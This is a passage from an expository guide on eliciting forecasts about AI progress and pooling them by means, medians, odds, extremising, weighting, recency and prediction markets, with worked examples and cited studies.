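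Wording a question precisely can narrow what it covers. LEAP asked forecasters what figure Our World in Data would report for private investment in AI. That series may miss much of what listed companies spend on their own research and data centres, so a forecaster could predict it perfectly and still be far off about total spending. Caviola and Saad told their experts to consider only digital minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, so that everyone would judge the same class. Anyone who quotes their median of 20% by 2030 needs to include that restriction.

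Respondents also need to know the current value, or baseline. Without it, many non-experts would have to guess the present value before forecasting the future one. But a wrong baseline misleads everyone, and averaging cannot remove a shared error. LEAP told its panel that generative AI assisted with 2% of American working hours. That figure came from an early version of a paper whose later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast for 2030, 18%, is nine times the baseline the panel saw but only about four times the revised midpoint. A better baseline could have doubled the panellists' answers if they were forecasting a multiple of the current value, but it might have changed nothing if they were picturing a typical office in 2030. An organiser who finds such an error soon enough can show the corrected figure to a random half of the panel and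 see whether it changes their answers.

Each question should ask for one quantity. "Will AI destroy jobs and increase inequality?" asks for two, and someone who expects only the first can't answer it accurately. The fault can be harder to spot. In the survey of economists and the public on AI's economic effects, one question asked about the wealth of the richest 10% of individuals, but the explanation beneath it referred to households. The researchers acknowledged the slip in a footnote.

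A pilot with lay readers can catch such faults before launch. The organiser gives the draft to people like the intended respondents and asks them to restate the question in their own words, then to describe an outcome that would prove their answer wrong. The pilot can be small. If one reader in ten misunderstands a question in the same way, a pilot with 20 people has an 88% chance of including at least one such reader. Experts are poor substitutes because they may fill a gap in the wording without noticing it.

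The final survey should still check comprehension, preferably with an invented outcome. For LEAP's question, respondents could read that 30 of 100 panellists chose "rapid" in 2030 and say which forecast would have been exactly right. A second item could ask whether that forecast would still be right if AI progress had been slow. Anyone who says no has taken the question to be about AI rather than the panel. Explaining the mistake and letting people try again is better than removing everyone who fails, because removal changes who is in the sample. If many people fail, the question needs rewriting.

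*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* excluded people who both averaged under 15 minutes per survey and wrote explanations averaging under ten words. This check for effort removed 2 experts and 35 members of the public, but it would not catch a careful person who had misread the question. Written explanations are more useful for that, since they often show which question someone had in mind. The researchers also compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not. Neither group consistently expected more AI progress than the other, which is some evidence that carelessness did not cause the gap between the public and the experts.

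### Percentages and odds

The format of the answer can matter more than anything else in the question. The Institute's 2022 tournament had a companion survey of the public, whose respondents were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams, writing with the Institute. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered with a percentage. The median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000, when they gave odds in the form "1 in X" and were shown examples of rare events such as being struck by lightning.

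The answer format and the examples changed together, so the comparison does not show which of them mattered. Percentages may push answers up, because someone who types whole numbers cannot give an answer between 0% and 1%, and 1% is 150,000 times the lower median. Odds may push answers down, because people usually use them to talk about unlikely events such as winning the lottery or being struck by lightning. The examples could also have pushed answers down by suggesting what a normal answer looks like. An organiser could separate these effects by randomly assigning people to four versions of the question, with percentages or odds and with or without the examples. Staff at the Institute expected experts and superforecasters to be less sensitive to the format than the public, but the survey did not test this.

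Neither median should be treated as the public's real belief, because many respondents probably had no number in mind before taking the survey. Percentages are familiar and likely to do little harm for events that are neither very rare nor nearly certain. For rare events, an organiser should try both formats on risks with known frequencies and see which produces smaller errors. If the two formats still give answers that differ by a factor of thousands on the question of interest, the organiser should report that the survey could not measure the probability.

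### When to show people the others' answers

Seeing other people's answers can make individuals more accurate without helping the group. In the earlier example, three people estimated 40, 60 and 80 when the truth was 73. If each sees the mean of 60 and moves halfway towards it, their new estimates are 50, 60 and 70. Their average squared error drops from 435.7 to 235.7, but their mean is still 60, which is 13 points too low. The panel now looks more certain, so an observer who takes agreement as a sign of accuracy will trust it too much. If the other two instead see only the first answer and move halfway towards it, the estimates become 40, 50 and 60, and the mean is 23 points too low.

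Researchers have found the same loss of diversity outside AI. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues had students estimate facts about geography and crime over five rounds. Students who saw others' estimates between rounds gave more similar answers and grew more confident, but their collective estimate did not become reliably more accurate.

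The Delphi method tries to keep the benefits of discussion without the pressure to conform. People answer privately, an organiser returns an anonymous summary of the answers and often the reasons for them, and everyone may then revise. Gene Rowe and George Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed experiments in several fields and found that Delphi groups usually beat both simple averages and ordinary group discussion. The likely reason is that people who know less change their answers more. Suppose three people answer 40, 60 and 80, and the true value is 73. If the person who said 80 has good reasons and doesn't move, while the person who said 40 moves halfway to the mean of 60, the new mean is 63.3, which is closer to the truth. If the person who said 40 stubbornly refuses to move and the person who said 80 moves halfway instead, the mean drops to 56.7 and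 Delphi has made the estimate worse. Non-experts who all rely on the same headlines may have little to teach each other, so the summary should include their reasons as well as their numbers.

More discussion does not guarantee agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation over four months, after which superforecasters and experts remained far apart on the risk of extinction from AI. People also drop out of long procedures, as 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts did in this tournament.

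Organisers sometimes show respondents other people's answers without meaning to run a second round. The survey on AI's economic effects told respondents that an earlier panel had, on average, expected 29.8% of its members to choose "slow", 47.9% "moderate" and 22.3% "rapid". The public's median probabilities for the three scenarios were then 30%, 45% and 19%. Economists saw the same text and gave 40%, 50% and 10%. The public may have copied the figures or may have agreed with them, and there is no way to tell without a group that did not see them. The safest procedure is to record private answers, then show the summary, and keep both sets of answers for separate scoring.

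### Paying for accuracy

A scoring rule is proper if it rewards honesty, as the Brier score does, and organisers can base payments on such a rule. If the payment is $10 minus ten times the Brier score on a question, a person who believes 70% can expect $7.90 for saying so and $7.80 for saying 60%. The rule discourages gross exaggeration, but ten cents is a weak reason to think hard about the difference between 60% and 70%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* combined prizes for accuracy with a flat fee per survey, $166.67 for experts and $8 for members of the public. It used the Brier score for probabilities and squared error for single estimates. For a 25th percentile, the value that a forecaster thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, it used a rule that penalises each unit of error three times as heavily when the outcome is lower than the forecast as when it is higher. The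 report cites earlier work in which such incentives improved accuracy. Contests that reward only the winner no longer reward honesty in this way, and questions about 2040 need some other reward because few people will work today for a payment that far off. Payment also can't correct a misread question, since LEAP's rule would reward the imaginary panellist for answering 36% while a reader of the report wanted to know about the 23%.

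## Pooling forecasts without weights

Once a panel has answered, the organiser has to combine the answers into one number. Suppose five people estimate the chance that an AI model will pass a certain test by the end of next year as 5%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 90%. Unweighted rules, which give no forecaster a larger say because of who they are, produce results from 30% to 37%, depending on the rule.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
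|---|---|---|
| Mean | (5 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 90) / 5 | 37% |
| Median | the middle answer | 30% |
| Trimmed mean | (20 + 30 + 40) / 3 | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | fifth root of the five odds multiplied together | 34% |

### What each rule assumes about errors

The mean works well when forecasts are as likely to be too high as too low by any given amount. Errors can't be symmetric in this way near the ends of the scale. If the best possible forecast is 90%, a forecast can be at most 10 points too high but up to 90 points too low. The mean of many noisy forecasts therefore tends to be too close to 50%.

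The median is accurate if equal numbers of people err high and low, regardless of how far off they are. If the person who said 90% had said 99%, the mean would rise to 39%, but the median would stay at 30%. This resistance to extreme answers also makes the median harder to rig. The median is always at least as close to the truth as half the panel, because everyone on the side farther from the truth is at least as wrong. The mean has no such guarantee. *Wisdom of crowds* describes a panel of 39 economists forecasting American GDP in which four extreme answers pulled the mean so far off that about 85% of the panel were more accurate. The median's weakness is that in a small panel it depends heavily on who happens to be in the middle.

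A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of answers from each end and averages the rest, on the assumption that the most extreme answers are mostly error. The example drops one answer in five from each end. A 10% trim, a common choice, would drop nobody from a panel this small. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) tested trimming on forecasts from a four-year geopolitical tournament. The average of untrained volunteers' probabilities was biased, largely because averaging pulls forecasts towards 50%. Enough trimming almost removed this bias. For superforecasters, trimming made hardly any difference. The researchers found no principled way to decide how much to trim from a single set of forecasts.

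The fourth rule works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The five forecasts become odds of 0.053, 0.25, 0.43, 0.67 and 9. Their product is 0.0338, and its fifth root is 0.508, which converts back to a probability of 0.508 / 1.508, or 34%. This rule assumes that errors are symmetrical as ratios, so that a forecaster is as likely to double the correct odds as to halve them. That is more plausible near 0% and 100%, where the step from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds.

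The disadvantage is that one very confident person can move the result a long way. Changing the 90% to 99% raises the pooled figure from 34% to 45%. An answer of 100% has infinite odds, so it would make the pooled figure 100% whatever the others said, unless someone else said 0%, in which case the pooled figure is undefined. Organisers therefore replace such answers with slightly less extreme ones. Satopää and colleagues used 99%. In the example, replacing an answer of 100% with 99% would give a pooled figure of 45%, while replacing it with 99.9% would give 57%. This arbitrary choice can matter more than the choice between the mean and the median.

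For rare events, the rules can give results that differ by a large factor. If three people put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 0.01% and 0.0001%, the odds method gives 0.01%, while the mean is 0.34% and mostly reflects the highest estimate.

Satopää and colleagues recommend the probit average, a close relative of the odds method that stretches the ends of the probability scale in a similar way. On untrained volunteers' forecasts, it removed random error without pulling the result towards 50%. Douven found the opposite order among his 15 language models, with a Brier score of 0.313 for the plain mean, 0.343 for the median and a worse score for the odds method. But those forecasts were less accurate than answering 50% every time, so a rule that pulls towards 50% was bound to score well. The mean would not have that advantage with a panel of reasonably competent people.

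### Why an average can be too timid

Even a suitable average can be too cautious when each forecaster has only part of the evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Someone who has seen h heads in n flips should put the chance of heads on the next flip at (h + 1) / (n + 2). If two people each see one flip land heads, both say 2/3, and all four rules return 2/3. That is correct if they watched the same flip, but if they watched different flips, they have seen two heads in two flips between them, and the correct answer is 3/4. Ten people who had each seen a different flip land heads would still each say 2/3, although their combined evidence supports 11/12.

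Extremising moves a pooled probability away from 50% to make up for evidence that the forecasters did not share. The usual formula raises the pooled odds to a power a greater than 1:

extremised odds = (pooled odds)^a

With a = 2, the five forecasts' pooled odds fall from 0.508 to 0.258, and the probability from 34% to about 21%. For a pooled probability p, the adjusted probability is p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a).

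In the coin example, the right exponent depends on what people know. If two people each saw a different flip, the odds should move from 2 to 3, which takes an exponent of 1.58. If ten people each saw a different flip, the odds should be 11, which takes an exponent of 3.46. If everyone saw the same flip, the right exponent is 1, which leaves the average unchanged.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, argue that averages of real forecasts are too close to 50%. One reason is the lopsided error near the ends of the scale, which affects the mean but not the median. The other is that people make less extreme forecasts when they know they are missing information. Someone whose own evidence points strongly to "yes" may say only 60%, because the evidence they haven't seen could point the other way. This caution is sensible for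 one person, but the group has seen more of the evidence than any member, so its forecast can be more confident. Taking the median doesn't correct for this caution, so the median also needs extremising, though less than the mean does.

### The best exponent in tests

Baron and colleagues estimated the exponent from the first year of the same geopolitical tournament, in which 1,973 people forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. On each question, forecasters rated their own expertise on a five-point scale, and the researchers split them into a less expert and a more expert half. They found the exponent that gave the lowest average Brier score over 80 questions with two possible outcomes.

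| Forecasters | Pooled by | Best exponent | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |

The less expert half needed a larger correction, presumably because they felt they were missing more information and so forecast more cautiously. Applied to the five forecasts, their exponents would lower the mean from 37% to 16% and the median from 30% to 12%.

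The gap between the two halves' exponents, 3.08 and 2.43, is less certain than it looks. Baron and colleagues give an error of 0.09 for the 3.08, but that is only how much the exponent varied when they left out one question at a time. The standard formula for this method (the jackknife) multiplies that figure by about nine for a set of this size, which makes the uncertainty roughly 0.8, larger than the gap. The researchers also chose each exponent on the questions they used to score it, so the improvements would probably be smaller on new questions. The "experts" were only people who thought they knew the subject, so the table cannot be used to tell which exponent suits superforecasters. In later work, the same group found cases where the best exponent was below 1, probably because the individual forecasts were already much too extreme.

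*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) gives some theoretical support for pushing a pooled forecast slightly towards the extremes. In its model, forecasters hold different information, and a small push is more likely to improve the probit average than to worsen it. The result does not cover large pushes, and it does not guarantee an improvement on any single question.

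### When extremising does harm

The formula makes the same adjustment whether the judges' evidence is shared or separate, and whether their forecasts reflect evidence or bias. Suppose lay judges have all read the same sensational headline and their pooled forecast is 80%, when the available evidence supports 60%. Extremising with a = 2 raises the forecast to 94%, which increases the error from 20 percentage points to 34.

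Extremising would have made some past forecasts about AI worse. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to four results that AI systems later achieved. Extremising each of the four forecasts separately with a = 2 would have cut their average to 1.9%, and lowered the forecast for a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad from 2.3% to 0.06%. Those four surprises are a harsh test, but the public probably underestimates AI progress too.

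*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) works out the correct adjustment in several models of how forecasters learn. The more information forecasters share, the less the pooled forecast should be extremised, and the more often it should be made less extreme instead. Satopää and colleagues saw a similar effect in real forecasts when they tried a more elaborate method, which estimates how much of the disagreement comes from separate information and extremises accordingly. It was the most accurate statistical rule overall, but it did worse than the probit average in groups of ten made up almost entirely of teammates who had been discussing the questions. The teammates' remaining disagreements were mostly noise, and the method treated some of that noise as information.

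The usual formula can also push the pooled forecast in the wrong direction. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) considers a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have evidence that rain is more likely than usual, so the pooled forecast should go up. The usual formula with a = 2 lowers it to 16%, because it pushes forecasts away from 50%. To push away from the base rate instead, the organiser divides the pooled odds by the base-rate odds, raises the result to the power a and multiplies by the base-rate odds again. This gives 42%. If similar milestones had happened 20% of the time, the same correction would turn the 34% from the five forecasts into 51%, instead of the 21% given by the usual formula. A one-off AI milestone seldom has an agreed base rate, so the organiser may have to guess which way to push.

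Whether extremising improves a pooled AI forecast depends heavily on the crowd of models. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches the news and makes several separate forecasts of each event. The paper reports that language models hedge, giving perhaps 60% when 85% would be right, and that simple extremising often improved accuracy a great deal. Douven's models worked without news and were wrong so often that extremising their average would probably have made it less accurate.

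*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post that argues for the practice, concedes that the exponent gives the analyst one more number to choose. An organiser who picks it after seeing the outcomes can make almost any panel look better. It is safer to fit the exponent on the panel's earlier questions, fix it before the next round and publish the plain average as well. A lay panel that answers questions about AI and has no record yet should use a = 1.

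### Dates, quantities and "never"

Forecasts of dates and quantities usually have a long tail on one side. Suppose five people are asked in 2026 when AI will reach some milestone, and they answer 2028, 2030, 2035, 2050 and 2200. The mean is 2069, later than four of the five answers, and the median is 2035. The geometric mean of the waiting times (2, 4, 9, 24 and 174 years) is about 12 years, which gives 2038. Like the odds method, the geometric mean assumes that people are as likely to double the right answer as to halve it. It is a reasonable choice for quantities such as computing power or investment, where answers can differ by a factor of a hundred.

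"Never" has no place in a mean. Suppose seven people answer 2028, 2030, 2035, 2045, 2060, "never" and "never".

| Treatment of "never" | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 2035 | 2040 |
| Ranked after every date | 2045 | none |
| Entered as 2100 | 2045 | 2057 |
| Entered as 3000 | 2045 | 2314 |

Leaving out the "never" answers moves the median ten years earlier and limits it to people who expect the milestone to happen. That median would still be 2035 if a hundred more people answered "never". Ranking "never" after every year uses everybody's answer without inventing a year. If more than half of the panel answers "never", the median is "never", and the organiser should report that instead of a date. "Don't know" is a separate answer and shouldn't count as "never".

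A single year can be ambiguous even when nobody answers "never". Someone might see a 60% chance that the milestone will ever happen and, if it does, an even chance that it happens by 2045, which makes the overall chance by 2045 only 30%. They might answer "2045", or they might give the much later year by which their overall chance reaches 50%. The organiser can avoid this problem by asking for the probability that the milestone will have happened by each of 2030, 2040, 2060 and 2100, then pooling the answers for each date like any other probabilities.

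Pooling probabilities also keeps disagreements visible. If one person is almost sure an event will happen in 2030 and another is almost sure it will happen in 2060, averaging the years gives 2045, when neither expects it. Averaging their probabilities gives about an even chance of each year.

*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* extends extremising to quantities by moving the average forecast further from the value people would expect without special evidence. That works for tomorrow's temperature, which has a known seasonal average, but few AI milestones have a comparable baseline.

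### How much a simple average gains

The largest tests of simple averaging use the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia collects economists' predictions every quarter. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* analysed 15,455 sets of predictions, with an average of 35 economists in each. A randomly chosen economist was off by an average of 22%, the group's mean prediction by 20% and the median by 19%. The best economist in each set, whom nobody could have identified beforehand, was off by 15%. The mean beat most of the economists in 67% of the sets and all of them in 1.5%. The median was closer than the mean in 50.4% of the sets.

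*Wisdom of crowds* had earlier found a similar result in 8,650 sets from the same survey. It also simulated economists with the same spread of answers but no shared bias, and their mean beat most of the panel in 99.8% of the sets. The real economists must therefore have shared many of their errors. Under the earlier formula, averaging 35 people's answers would reduce the error from 22% to roughly 20% if their errors correlated at 0.8, and to about 12% if they correlated at 0.3. Pooling helped lay people more on some tasks than on others. A random participant had a 15% chance of beating the crowd at judging the length of a paper strip and a 38% chance at guessing the number of pages in a book.

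Douven cites these two papers when he calls the crowd's advantage "often modest". They share a database and an author, José Fontanari, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. A few very large errors also account for much of their average error. The pooled forecast was within 5% of the truth in 58% of the sets and off by more than 100% in about 3%. Errors that large can easily happen when the true figure is close to zero.

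Other findings are more favourable to unweighted pooling. The mean guess of the weight of Galton's ox was almost exactly right, and taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation in the 2022 tournament. In Satopää and colleagues' data, averaging lowered untrained volunteers' Brier scores by about 0.05. Reduced random error improved the scores by 0.07, but added bias and lost information worsened them by 0.02.

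Part of the difference arises because averaging removes scatter, and untrained volunteers' forecasts scatter more widely than those of economists, who study the same official statistics. The Brier score also squares errors, while the studies of economists used unsquared errors, so the two sets of results would look different even if the crowds were equally useful. In the earlier example of guesses of 40, 60 and 80, averaging reduced the squared error by 61% but the distance from the truth by only 26%.

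A simple average is still worth using because it takes almost no effort and nobody knows in advance which forecaster to trust instead. But it doesn't justify paying for a huge panel, since Satopää and colleagues found only a small further gain when they enlarged groups of untrained volunteers from 5 to 75.

### Which rule to use

| Situation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Probabilities from a lay panel, with some careless or extreme answers | Median |
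| Probabilities from a few careful forecasters, none at 0% or 100% | Geometric mean of odds |
| A small panel with one or two likely mistakes | Trimmed mean, with the share fixed in advance |
| Forecasts mostly between 20% and 80%, with no wild answers | Mean |
| Separate evidence and a record of resolved questions | Any of these, extremised with an exponent fitted to that record |
| Shared headlines, or no record | No extremising |
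| Quantities that differ by large factors | Median or geometric mean |
| Dates, with some "never" answers | Median with "never" ranked last, plus the share who said it |

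## Weighting some judges more than others

Weighted pooling counts some people's judgements more than others' for a stated reason. The five earlier forecasts (5%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 90%) had a plain average of 37%. If the person who said 20% has the best record and their forecast counts three times as much as each of the others, the weighted mean is (5 + 3 × 20 + 30 + 40 + 90) / 7, or about 32%.

Davis-Stober and colleagues proved that some set of weights, fixed in advance, always gives a crowd a smaller expected squared error than a member picked at random. The plain average can do worse than the randomly picked member if the pick is likely to be one of the better judges. But the proof doesn't show how to find the right weights. *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field, reports that the plain average often beats weighted combinations of estimates.

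### Past accuracy

The Good Judgment Project, the research team that first identified superforecasters, tested weights based on past accuracy. More than 2,400 people forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. Members of the team wrote in Scientific American that the participants were large crowds of non-experts, and that the team randomly assigned them to a prediction market or a poll. Poll participants entered probabilities, either alone or in teams. In the University of Pennsylvania Almanac article *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets*, Pavel Atanasov said the weights reflected each person's track record and behaviour.

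*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll's forecasts. The team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then recalibrated the result (an adjustment that can include extremising). This is good evidence for the combined method, but it doesn't show how much the weights contributed, and the method wasn't tested on AI questions.

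Weighting judges by their own accuracy can also be a mistake, because an accurate person who always agrees with everyone else adds nothing to the pool. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, proposed weighting judges by their contribution instead. A judge's contribution is how much worse the pooled forecast scores, on average, when the analyst removes that judge. Judges with negative contributions get no weight, and the rest get weights in proportion to their contributions.

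Suppose three judges forecast two events, both of which happen. The plain average of all three has a Brier score of 0.164.

| Judge | Forecasts | Own Brier score | Pool's score without this judge | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80%, 40% | 0.20 | 0.160 | −0.004 |
| B | 80%, 40% | 0.20 | 0.160 | −0.004 |
| C | 40%, 80% | 0.20 | 0.200 | +0.036 |

All three are equally accurate, so weighting them by their individual scores would give them equal weights. C contributes most because C is right where the others are wrong. But the method can drop useful judges. A and B duplicate each other, so removing either one alone doesn't make the pool less accurate, and the rule drops both. That leaves C alone with a score of 0.20, which is worse than the plain average. The best weights here would be a quarter each for A and B and a half for C. Losing useful duplicates should matter less in a crowd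 of hundreds, where many people make a positive contribution.

*Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* tested contribution weights with 1,233 judges and almost 200 current events, and found that they outperformed both equal weights and weights based on each judge's own performance. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied the method to several years of a geopolitical tournament. In a slide summary of the work, *Contribution weighted model*, Chen says the method works best when the crowd contains some expertise from training or teamwork, so it may work less well with an untrained lay panel. Current events also differ greatly from AI benchmarks, though volunteers' habits of mind may well carry over.

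A cruder option is to keep a small group with good records and drop everybody else. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Crowd prediction systems*, compared large crowds of ordinary tournament forecasters with small elite ones, again on the project's geopolitical data, and found that the small elite crowds were more accurate. Many intermediate options exist. One family of rules in *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (2017) makes a judge's weight shrink exponentially with rank, at a rate the analyst chooses. A rate of zero gives all judges equal weight, and a very high rate gives nearly all the weight to the top-ranked judge.

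### Why short records mislead

Suppose two people, A and B, estimate benchmark scores. Their errors are independent and centred on zero, with a typical size of 10 points for A and 12 for B. The ideal weights are inversely proportional to the squares of these sizes, so A gets 59% and B gets 41%. The weighted average then has an expected squared error of 59.0, compared with 61.0 for the plain average. Knowing exactly how accurate each person is would therefore reduce the expected squared error by only about 3%.

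In practice, the organiser has to estimate the weights from past questions. After ten questions, there is a 29% chance that B looks like the better judge. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected results are:

| Weights | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Ideal | 59.0 |
| Equal | 61.0 |
| Estimated from 10 questions | 64.3 |
| Estimated from 30 questions | 60.9 |
| Estimated from 100 questions | 59.6 |

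The organiser needs nearly 30 resolved questions just to match the plain average. With more judges, the organiser has more weights to estimate, and each estimate adds error.

When judges differ greatly in skill, weighting them can help even if their records are short. If B's typical error is 20 points, the plain average has an expected squared error of 125, and weights estimated from only five questions reduce it to about 93. Lay panels often include a few people who answer carelessly, and a short record may be enough to justify giving them less weight, though ranking the careful majority takes a much longer one.

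A compromise is to move only halfway from equal weights to the estimated ones. In the first example, with ten past questions, this gives an error of 60.9, only slightly better than the plain average, but the organiser avoids most of the damage from a misleading record.

### Test questions with known answers

An organiser who can't wait for forecasts to resolve can test the judges on questions whose answers are known, but not to them. Roger Cooke's classical model, which risk analysts have used since the early 1990s, sets its weights this way. For each test question, an expert gives three values: one that they think the truth has a 5% chance of being below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance.

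For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of true answers should be below the low value, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above the high value. The calibration score measures how compatible the expert's results are with those shares. The analyst calculates

2n × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where n is the number of test questions, pᵢ are the four expected shares and sᵢ are the expert's actual shares. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance, which the analyst reads from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

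Suppose the counts in the four ranges on ten questions are 1, 4, 5 and 0 for expert A, and 3, 2, 2 and 3 for expert B. A's calibration score is 0.68. B's is 0.002, because B was far too sure, with six of the ten answers falling outside a range that should hold 90% of them.

A second score, for information, is higher for experts whose ranges are narrow compared with the full span of plausible values. Without it, somebody could earn a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration is below a cutoff. Calibration usually affects the weight much more than information does. Even if B's information score were three times A's, A would get over a hundred times B's weight.

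Researchers disagree about whether these weights help on new questions. Early evaluations scored the weighted pool on the same test questions that had set the weights, which makes the pool look more accurate than it is. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Robert Clemen (2008) instead left out one question at a time, set the weights from the rest, and scored the pool on the missing question. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If each method were equally likely to win a study, a result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in five. Defenders of the method replied that this check is biased against it. Leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong makes that expert look better, so the expert gets too much weight on that same question.

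In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) used 80% of the test questions to set the judges' weights and the rest to score them. Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, where the score was calibration multiplied by information. But the weighted pool was less well calibrated than the equally weighted one, and scored higher because its ranges were much narrower. Someone who needs good calibration more than narrow ranges could reasonably choose equal weights.

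The judges in those studies were specialists, and the questions were not about AI. The approach would be easy to try on a lay panel, with test questions about last month's benchmark results, for example. But people answering online could look up the answers, and knowing recent scores may not help much with predicting future ones.

### Recency

A forecast made before a major model release may be out of date, however good the forecaster is. Recency weights give newer forecasts more influence and require only the time of each forecast. Metaculus, a site where volunteers forecast world events, uses them for its main pooled number, the Community Prediction. It keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and takes a weighted median in which forecast number n has a weight proportional to e^√n.

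With 100 forecasters numbered from oldest to newest, number 81 counts about 37% as much as the newest, and number 25 counts less than 1% as much. The newest 13 hold just over half the total weight. If all 13 say 80% or more, the Community Prediction will be at least 80%, whatever the other 87 say.

Metaculus also withdraws old forecasts automatically. By default, a forecast expires after 10% of the question's lifetime (a year on a ten-year question) unless its owner updates or confirms it. Anyone can change that percentage. The Community Prediction excludes bots by default.

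These rules keep the number current, but they can make it jumpy. If a striking demonstration brings in a dozen newcomers, their first reactions can outweigh the considered views of people who saw no reason to change their minds and haven't confirmed their forecasts. A survey that collects all its answers in one week gains almost nothing from recency weights. The Good Judgment Project used a recency rule in its winning polls, but combined it with the other adjustments, so its result doesn't show how much recency alone adds. Its questions were also about geopolitics rather than AI.

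### Surprisingly popular answers

Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a way to favour better-informed people without using their track records. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose 60% of a crowd say that a model passed a test, but on average people expected 75% to say so. "No" got 40% of the votes, more than the 25% people expected, so the rule picks "no" against the majority.

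To see why that can be right, suppose everyone knows how the crowd would vote if the model passed and if it failed. If it passed, 90% would say "yes". If it failed, 60% would still say "yes", because the company's announcement was misleading. Nobody is sure whether it passed, so each person predicts a "yes" vote between 60% and 90%. Those who think it passed might predict 80%, and those who think it failed 67.5%, which gives the average of 75%. The actual vote must be either 60% or 90%, and a vote of 60% means the model failed.

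The argument assumes that people answer honestly and understand how opinion depends on the truth. Above all, some of them must know something the others don't and realise that most people don't know it. The standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. People who wrongly say "yes" expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who know the capital is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered.

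Prelec and his colleagues tested the rule on American state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. Students answered the questions about capitals, but dermatologists judged the lesions, so only part of the evidence comes from lay people. Abraham Rutchick and colleagues (2020) later ran three studies, on football games, basketball games and the 2018 American midterm elections. They found that the rule did slightly better than other methods when the judges had shown that they knew the subject. Neither set of tests covered AI.

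The rule has little information to use when hardly anyone knows the answer. Suppose 5% of a crowd know that the model failed and the rest guess at random, so that 47.5% say "yes" and 52.5% say "no". If people expect an even split, "no" is only 2.5 points more popular than predicted. In a crowd of 100, chance alone typically shifts the vote by 5 points, so the rule would often pick the wrong answer. It would take a crowd of about 1,600 for the 2.5-point gap to be twice the typical chance shift. If nobody knows the answer, the result depends only on chance and on people's mistaken beliefs about how others will vote.

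The rule can also fail on very easy questions. If 97% correctly say "yes" and people expected 98%, the rule picks "no". An organiser could require a minimum gap between the actual and expected shares before overruling a large majority. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) uses the same two answers from each person in a full statistical model.

### Money

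In a prediction market, people choose their own weights by deciding how much to bet. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event is 80% likely will buy at 60 cents, and someone who thinks it is 30% likely will sell at that price. The price rises while buyers want more contracts than sellers offer, and settles where the two amounts match.

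How much people trade depends on their wealth, their beliefs and their attitude to risk. If everyone bets to maximise the long-run growth of their money, a trader with wealth W and belief p will want to buy W(p − q) / [q(1 − q)] contracts at price q, or to sell if that number is negative. When purchases and sales balance, the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth.

Suppose three traders have $100, $100 and $800, and put the chance of an event at 30%, 60% and 80%. Their plain average is 57%, but the price settles at 73 cents. The richest trader buys about 284 contracts, 218 from the first trader and 66 from the second. If the event happens, the richest trader ends up with $877, the second with $82 and the first with $41, so the most accurate of the three gains influence over the next price without an analyst having to estimate anyone's skill. But a trader who starts out rich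 has a lot of influence whether or not they know anything, and can use it to move the price deliberately.

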